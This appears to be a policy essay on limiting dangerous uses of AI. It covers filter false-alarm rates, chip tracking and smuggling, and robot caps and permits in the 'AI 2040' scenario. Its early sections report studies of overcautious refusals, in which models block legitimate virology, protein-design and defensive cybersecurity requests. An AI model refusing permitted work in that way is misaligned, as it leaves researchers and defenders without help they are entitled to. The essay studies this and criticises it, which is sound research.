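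A filter can raise fewer flags without getting better at recognising danger. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of the company's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. The policy also affects what counts as a false alarm. A company that has decided to block professional virology can count a blocked virologist as a success. That may be why Anthropic lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates, even though biologists still complain about refusals.

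#### Comparing models

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the protein. One version used a harmless human protein, another a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under tighter controls. In May 2026, they gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

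A high refusal rate was a poor sign of good judgement. Weidener and colleagues therefore also measured

J = share of highest-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting any more of the highest-risk prompts, which means it had become more likely to refuse harmless ones. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, so they probably came from a standard filter rather than case-by-case assessment.

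The score rewards a model for refusing the highest-risk prompts, even though these too described legitimate research, so a model could do well just by reacting to the name of an organism. Weidener and colleagues separately tested 15 prompts that asked for something clearly harmful. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, while three hardly ever refused.

Another system, *BioFirewall* (2026), screens AI agents' plans for genetic engineering at the design stage. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1.03%, or about 103,000 a day at 10 million requests a day. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate plans with no refusals. The test plans also followed fixed templates, while real researchers word their plans in their own ways. The result doesn't measure how many dangerous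 plans the system would catch.

#### Words that sound like an attack

Cybersecurity has the same difficulty as biology, because defenders and attackers discuss the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, two of a defender's most important jobs. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

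The models more often refused students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them. The three models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently, but a model can't verify a claim about someone's job from the words alone.

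In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical substance instead of its topic or stated purpose. They weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how harmful the attack could be and how technically complex the task is against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. This would probably help with the students' requests. It would help less with the robot wrist, because its technical substance is the same in a harmless project and a dangerous one.

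No one seems to have published comparable figures for robotics or chip design, probably because developers don't filter ordinary work in those fields. Anthropic's recently added filters for weapons development may provide some evidence, since they have to distinguish a rocket's guidance system from a hobby drone's.

### Request, user, project and physical result

A filter checks one request or conversation at a time. Developers and governments can also look at who is asking, the wider project, or what somebody eventually builds.

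| Object of the check | What an observer can see | What the observer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Technical content and any stated purpose | Related work, the number of copies and later uses |
| User | Identity, employer, security arrangements and past conduct | What others do with a trusted user's work |
| Project | Patterns across many requests and accounts | Work on other AI services or offline |
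| Physical result | Machines, factories, materials and their locations | Designs that nobody has built, and small laboratories |

Checking users deals with the problem the students had, because a company can verify a person's job separately from the conversation. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can get in the way of useful research. The programme offers selected institutions a less restricted service after OpenAI reviews their governance and safety arrangements. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends stricter user checks for riskier tools. Anthropic has concluded that vetted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, because no filter can reliably determine a user's intent.

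Users' identities are also hard to establish. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Good credentials don't rule out risk either. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm, but it was worried partly about the state-backed institutions behind them.

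Investigators can learn more by looking at a whole project. Anthropic's investigators could connect the Yemeni group's autopilot work with its plans for missiles, which no single session fully revealed. Even then, Anthropic says it had only a limited view of the programme, and the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Such investigations also require a company to keep and read its customers' data. Under Anthropic's new arrangement for businesses, customers store the data themselves and by default carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets but is a weak safeguard when the concern is about the customer.

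Physical results are the best evidence of scale. An inspector can count a factory's robots without knowing which AI model helped to design them, and can count them again after the factory changes hands. But this evidence appears only after something has been built. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally relied on such evidence, investigating weapons programmes by studying recovered hardware. In biology, waiting for a visible result could be disastrous, and inspectors may find little to see in a small laboratory.

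### Narrow controls and harm from scale

Much of this evidence favours controls on particular capabilities, users and actions over restrictions on whole fields. Linder and colleagues argue for this approach in cybersecurity because they think broad topic bans hamper defenders and produce inconsistent decisions. With Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic allowed people to find vulnerabilities but not to write exploits, so it could help more defenders while still blocking the more dangerous step. In biology, a company can allow questions about giraffes and lab results while reserving virus design for vetted researchers.

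Supporters of field-wide restrictions can reply that these controls would never detect harm from scale. If 1,000 companies each used AI to design and build 1,000 robot arms a year, together they would add a million robots a year. Every request could be harmless, every user could have passed the checks, and every project could have a sensible commercial purpose, but no one could tell from any one company's records whether a million was too many.

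The reply is correct, but it is a poor argument for filtering requests across the whole field. If the harm comes from the total number of robots, a government can count them and limit production without relying on an AI model's predictions about which engineers are dangerous.

Counting might be too slow in some cases. If the number of robots doubled every year, year-old figures would be too low by half. By the time a new maker of lithography machines produced its first machine, it might also have knowledge that nobody could take away. Information from the design stage could give earlier warning, and collecting it doesn't require refusing to help anyone. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures that barely affect ordinary use but make later action easier, such as keeping records of what a model produced and for whom. An AI company could help a customer plan its tenth robot factory and report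 the plan to a regulator. The customer would lose some privacy, and a company that wanted to avoid being reported could use an open-weight model on its own computers.

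## Restrictions on AI services, production and location

A government worried about robots, chips or engineered organisms could act well before there were finished products to count. It could restrict what AI models learn, what work AI services may help with, how much factories produce, or where AI-run industry may operate. Restricting models and services can stop a design before anyone builds it, but it affects many people who mean no harm. Restricting factories and sites affects far fewer people, but it works only if inspectors can find the factories.

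### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter to an attacker who gets only one attempt. But Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the new model lost only about a sixth of its improvement, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming.

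Unlike filtering requests, removing knowledge from a model still works after the developer releases the weights. Moonshot published the weights of one of its models on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and anyone could then run it without Moonshot seeing their requests. A skilled user could still train the missing material back in, as researchers partly did with the biology model Evo 2.

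For robotics, leaving relevant knowledge out of training data looks close to useless. Designing a lighter wrist joint for a robot takes the same mechanics, materials science and control theory as designing a bicycle or a lift, so a model without them would be bad at engineering in general. Chip-making equipment is a better candidate, because much of what ASML's staff know is unpublished and probably missing from training data already. A government could forbid AI developers to train on lithography companies' private records. This would have few drawbacks today, though it would rule out some of the AI tools these companies want for improving their own machines.

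### Closing an AI service to a field

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research in cryptography, which protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises the New York Times report, which says the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

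The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They chose to control particular results and uses instead of halting work across the field.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that discoveries should be disclosed carefully because nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause would also stop defensive work. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack,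 and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

A short pause could still be worthwhile if banks and software companies could replace a weak system before anyone else rediscovered the weakness. That depends on how far behind the rivals are, which is hard to know. Goldwasser's objection applies less strongly to robots and chips, because a rival with a better robot design still has to build a factory, whereas someone can use a mathematical result the day they learn it.

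Unlike most restrictions on AI services, the request covered the companies' own research as well as their customers'. A rule covering only customers would have left OpenAI and Anthropic free to search for weaknesses themselves. But the agency's arrangement would have concentrated the work in a small group answerable to an intelligence service, which might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret and use them.

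A milder restriction would permit only older models in a field. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its later revisions, the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that developers automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This was one of several tentative options. A government could apply the same rule to robot design. If the rule delayed the whole build-up by nine months and the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about 40% fewer robots at any given date. The number would still double every year, so the delay would remain nine months.

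Plan A places few restrictions on ordinary use of AI. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says data centres serving customers would keep their privacy, while those that train models would publish logs of their activity. The plan limits robots at the factory, so AI services don't need to filter out dangerous requests from engineers. It does ban open-weight models. Critics see this as a loss of privacy because people could no longer run a leading model on their own machines. One of the plan's authors has since written that it would still work reasonably well without the ban.

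### Tracking chips from the fab onwards

Before governments can limit the amount of compute, they have to know where it is. In *AI 2040*, this work starts in 2029. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including fabs, declare their big purchases and sales, and analysts from many countries compare the lists. The United States and China also send inspectors to each other's sites.

According to Hamamoto, declarations in the scenario begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, they cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of some 280 million. Investigators can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of the untraced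 chips in data centres. To find the rest, the two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

The last 0.5% would still be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the MIRI draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster above 16. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 4.2 million H100-equivalents of the same total missing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn that much compute into a decisive advantage. The calculation depends on uncertain guesses about how fast such a project could improve its algorithms, and the AI Futures Project says its own team disagreed about covert projects.

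New chips are easier to track because they all come from a few fabs. An inspector could count the wafers that enter a fab and the chips that leave it, but would also need to know the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, and has a yield of 70%. If the owner reported a yield of 60%, it could remove 60,000 working chips a month without recording them. A monitoring agreement would therefore have to give inspectors access to test results that chip makers now keep secret.

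Consumer hardware could become another gap. Nobody tracks graphics cards and games consoles, though today it would be hard to collect enough of them to matter. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that under Plan A, governments would reconsider exempting consumer hardware if its production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level. They might then sell permits for consumer chips too, require a design that can't train AI, or exempt only chips with that design.

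#### What smuggling shows

Export controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can control where chips go. On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China. Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

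Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and said Nvidia had followed the rules, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but that Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating.

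This is good evidence that a seller can lose track of its chips after the first sale. It is little help in estimating how many go missing, because Huang's admission didn't include a number, and it can't show whether the 1% in *AI 2040* is realistic. An international agreement would have some advantages over today's controls, because inspectors could have a legal right to enter warehouses, and China, which now has little reason to stop the chips arriving, would have promised to help find them. But a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have far more to gain from a hidden supply than an ordinary smuggler does.

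Lawmakers worry about remote access as well, because a Chinese company can rent time on chips that never leave a data centre in South-East Asia. A device that reported each chip's location would not detect this. Regulators would need to know who was using the chips, so the US rule on remote access that took effect in November focuses on a data centre's customers.

Enforcement also depends on governments wanting to enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A government that limited robots would face the same pressure from its own robot makers, probably with more jobs and money involved.

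### Caps, permits and zones in *AI 2040*

In the scenario *AI 2040*, countries limit how fast industry can grow once they know where the chips are. The members of the agreement, called the Consortium, allow AI-run industry only in special economic zones, which are monitored much like data centres. They also limit total production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year. In 2032, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

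The countries enforce these limits through cap-and-trade, in which a government divides its cap into permits that companies can buy and sell. If a warehouse company values a robot more than a car maker does, it can buy the car maker's permit, so no official has to decide which use is better. Demand in the scenario is so strong that a permit costs about $200,000 per robot.

Cap-and-trade suits a danger that comes from the total number of robots. It doesn't separate good uses from bad ones, since an arms maker pays the same price for a permit as a hospital. It also requires an agreed definition of a robot.

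#### Fourfold growth or one doubling a year

Fourfold annual growth means two doublings a year, and it adds up quickly. Three years after 2032, the American cap would be

80 million × 4³ = 5.12 billion robots,

or about 15 for every American. Yet in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that the countries in the scenario limit growth to "about one doubling a year". At that rate, the cap would reach 640 million robots, or about two for every American.

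The American caps would grow as follows under each version:

| Year | Robots, fourfold a year | Robots, one doubling a year | H100-equivalents, fourfold a year | H100-equivalents, one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 80 million | 80 million | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| 2033 | 320 million | 160 million | 20 billion | 10 billion |
| 2034 | 1.28 billion | 320 million | 80 billion | 20 billion |
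| 2035 | 5.12 billion | 640 million | 320 billion | 40 billion |

Both statements could be right if they refer to different things. Robots and chips might quadruple while the whole economy, which also includes land, houses and work people do for one another, only doubles. Output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033, which is close to doubling each year.

However, the scenario's compute figures also fit one doubling a year better. Hamamoto, who used the version current in October 2026, reports that the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034 and that the United States gets 35% of compute and robots. If the American cap of 5 billion was 35% of the world's compute in 2032, the total was then about 14 billion. Reaching 60 billion two years later requires roughly doubling each year. The written limit is fourfold growth, but compute in the story seems to grow at about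 half that multiple.

Whether the limit is one doubling a year or two would decide whether it had any effect. Binder estimates that automated industry using today's production methods would double about once a year, too slowly to reach a limit of two. That limit would matter only if cheap labour changed production so much that doubling took less than six months, and Binder's range for that case is four to eight months. A limit of one doubling a year would restrict growth in many more cases.

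The number of robots could grow faster than that at first, because there would be so few to start with. But the optimistic end of Epoch AI's forecast is 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Even if output then quadrupled in each of the next two years, the world would have made only 210 million by the end of 2032. The American share would be about 74 million, just below the American cap of 80 million. The scenario evidently assumes faster production, or its total includes many machines that aren't humanoids. If Epoch AI is right, companies would have more permits than they could use, so the permits would be worth very little.

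#### What the permits pay for

The robot in Forethought's example costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. With a $200,000 permit, it would take 15 months. Most investors would still accept that, so people would still want more robots at that price. A reviewer who otherwise largely endorses the plan expects permits to cost more than $200,000, given the scenario's other assumptions.

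If the United States sold 80 million robot permits at that price, it would collect $16 trillion, about half of the country's current annual output. Most of the money from robot and compute permits goes into a "Citizen's Dividend", which Hamamoto puts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032, or about $12 trillion in total. The payments rise to around $1 million by 2035. These figures come from the authors' economic model, which the AI Futures Project calls "relatively scrappy".

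The dividend gives voters a reason to support the cap, but also a reason to loosen it if selling more permits would bring in more money. Governments that depend on taxes from oil or gambling face a similar temptation.

#### The zones

Special zones make robots easier to count. An inspector can watch a zone's gates, measure its electricity use and compare the motors and chips going in with the machines coming out. Any robot factory outside a zone breaks the rule, so nobody has to prove what its owner intends. Governments would have to decide which existing factories count as AI-run industry and what happens to robots that leave a zone to work in homes or hospitals.

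A zone could control who enters a biology laboratory and what leaves it, but a small group could still work in an ordinary building elsewhere. Zones would therefore protect people mainly if the best equipment, materials and AI models for biology were available only inside them.

The plan also uses location to prepare for the deal's collapse. It puts new data centres where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war, with China building in Canada and the United States building in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, each side can return the other to roughly the amount of compute it had before. A large robot workforce poses a similar problem because it could quickly build new fabs. The plan calls for bombing the robots or making them destroy themselves, and the sympathetic reviewer asks how reliable that would be. A switch that could disable millions of robots at once would also be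 a valuable target for hackers.

### Objections to the caps

#### Dividing the total

The same reviewer sees no obvious way to divide the robot cap between the United States and China. The United States would object to caps based on current numbers, because China has more robots. Caps based on population would reduce China's lead but still give it about four times as many robots as the United States.

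The scenario gives 35% of robots and compute to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. If the American cap of 80 million robots were 35% of the world total, China could have about 46 million, and Americans would have about seven times as many per person. Much of the remaining 45% goes to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. China is ahead in robotics, so it seems unlikely to accept this share of robots unless it badly wanted the rest of the deal.

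One important advantage of fixed shares is that the American total stays at 1.75 times the Chinese total if every country's cap grows at the same rate. China might accept this permanent disadvantage if it expected to fall much further behind without a cap.

#### Lost growth

A cap would delay medicines, houses and cheaper goods as well as weapons. Suppose an economy could double every eight months, and a cap slowed this to one doubling a year. After ten years, the capped economy would be 1/32 of the size it could have been. It would reach that size five years later, but people who died in the meantime would never benefit.

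Kokotajlo told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers" and said that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, even with severe limits on robots, according to a footnote quoted by a reader below the AI Futures Project announcement. Hamamoto reports that the economic commentator James Pethokoukis doubts output could realistically grow by even 50% in a single year. If Pethokoukis is right, the cap would have little effect because growth would never reach it.

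Kokotajlo also says the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles. The countries in the story add it because they fear that very fast growth would be destabilising. The AI Futures Project has invited proposals for limiting growth without robot permits. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement and negotiating about them a year or two later, when there would still be little danger of fabs being rebuilt rapidly. But the reviewer worries that 2032 may be too late to soften a shock to employment, for which the reviewer's middle estimate is 2031.

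#### Who decides

Another critic argues that Plan A describes in detail how countries would watch each other and destroy each other's compute, but barely covers how they would settle ordinary disagreements. When countries in the scenario dispute whether a training method is safe, the outcome depends on what most of them think, weighted by their bargaining power. Trade agreements usually have procedures for settling disputes, and countries might refuse to make their economies so vulnerable without similar procedures.

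One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thinks that even this loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure could keep countries from signing at all. Experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

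Inspectors could at least check a robot cap by counting robots. But the countries would still need to agree on how to respond if one of them went 5% over its limit. Destroying its data centres would be far out of proportion, and doing nothing would encourage others to exceed their limits. Smaller penalties, such as fewer permits the next year, would be more credible, but somebody would need the authority to impose them.

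#### Politics at home

Robot permits could easily become a party issue. The sympathetic reviewer imagines American Democrats demanding strict caps to protect jobs while Republicans demand high caps to create wealth. Each election could then change the number of robots the United States wanted, and China would be unsure whether any agreement would survive the next election.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes China and the United States both have strengths that neither fully has. China can direct companies, land and power, but is much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger courts and private expertise, but can't direct industry as quickly. A robot cap would require American officials to hold back some of the country's most profitable companies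 and Chinese officials to open their factories to foreigners.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect agreement to be easy. It puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto. It now thinks it may be better to regulate within the United States first and seek an international agreement afterwards. That would postpone the problem of dividing the total, but American companies would complain that only they had to buy permits.

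### Closing the fabs instead

Some readers of *AI 2040* would rather stop the supply of chips than let it grow under a cap. Governments could halt production of lithography machines, close the most advanced fabs and wait for existing chips to wear out. One reader would also destroy the machines and split up the teams that know how to make them.

For the most advanced chips, a halt to the production of chip-making machines would be the easiest step to verify, because only ASML makes the EUV machines they require. But existing machines would continue to print chips for years, so a halt would mostly limit later growth. Closing the fabs would stop the supply of new chips immediately. If a tenth of the world's AI chips then failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would remain after five years. A cap that let the number of chips double each year would allow 32 times as many after five years,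 and one that let it quadruple would allow 1,024 times as many.

This difference matters if an agreement breaks down. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the extra compute in Plan A "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect it from serving customers to building superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would slow a runaway acceleration of AI progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If that relationship held in reverse, the 64-fold growth the cap allows between 2032 and 2035 would make a later race about 25 times faster. Plan A depends heavily on the threat of destroying the new data centres to prevent this. The sympathetic reviewer also doubts that speed is the main danger, because researchers might know much more about controlling AI by then.

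Closing the fabs would also slow the spread of robots, without requiring a definition of "robot". Robots need processors in their bodies and computing in data centres, and both would have to come from a shrinking supply shared with every other use. The compute cap in *AI 2040* is far too high to have this effect, because in 2032 it allows more than 60 H100-equivalents for each permitted American robot.

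Closing chip fabs would affect far more than AI. The most advanced fabs also make chips for phones and laptops, and closing older ones would disrupt production of cars and medical equipment. Governments would have to compensate the owners and persuade Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to give up some of their most valuable industries.

A shutdown would also make hidden chips more important. One of Plan A's authors thinks that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about a secret project with 100,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would be one part in 600,000 of the world's 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, but one part in 2,800 if the world's stock had stayed at 280 million. While negotiations over restarting AI research continued, the secret project could improve its algorithms and eventually overtake everyone who had obeyed the ban.

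Hamamoto reports that the authors are sympathetic to an indefinite halt but expect it to collapse within about a decade. Closed fabs would give some protection even then, because a country that wanted to race would first have to spend years rebuilding them. Robots that are good at construction could shorten that delay, so a government that closed its fabs might still need to limit robots.

Some people who favour heavy restrictions on chip supply would allow research on algorithms to continue, and think this approach could often gain 15 to 30 years. Allowing only enough production to replace worn-out AI chips would stop the stock of AI chips from growing without closing every fab, so phones and cars would still get their processors. Inspectors would then have to check that fabs licensed to make phone chips were not also making AI chips.
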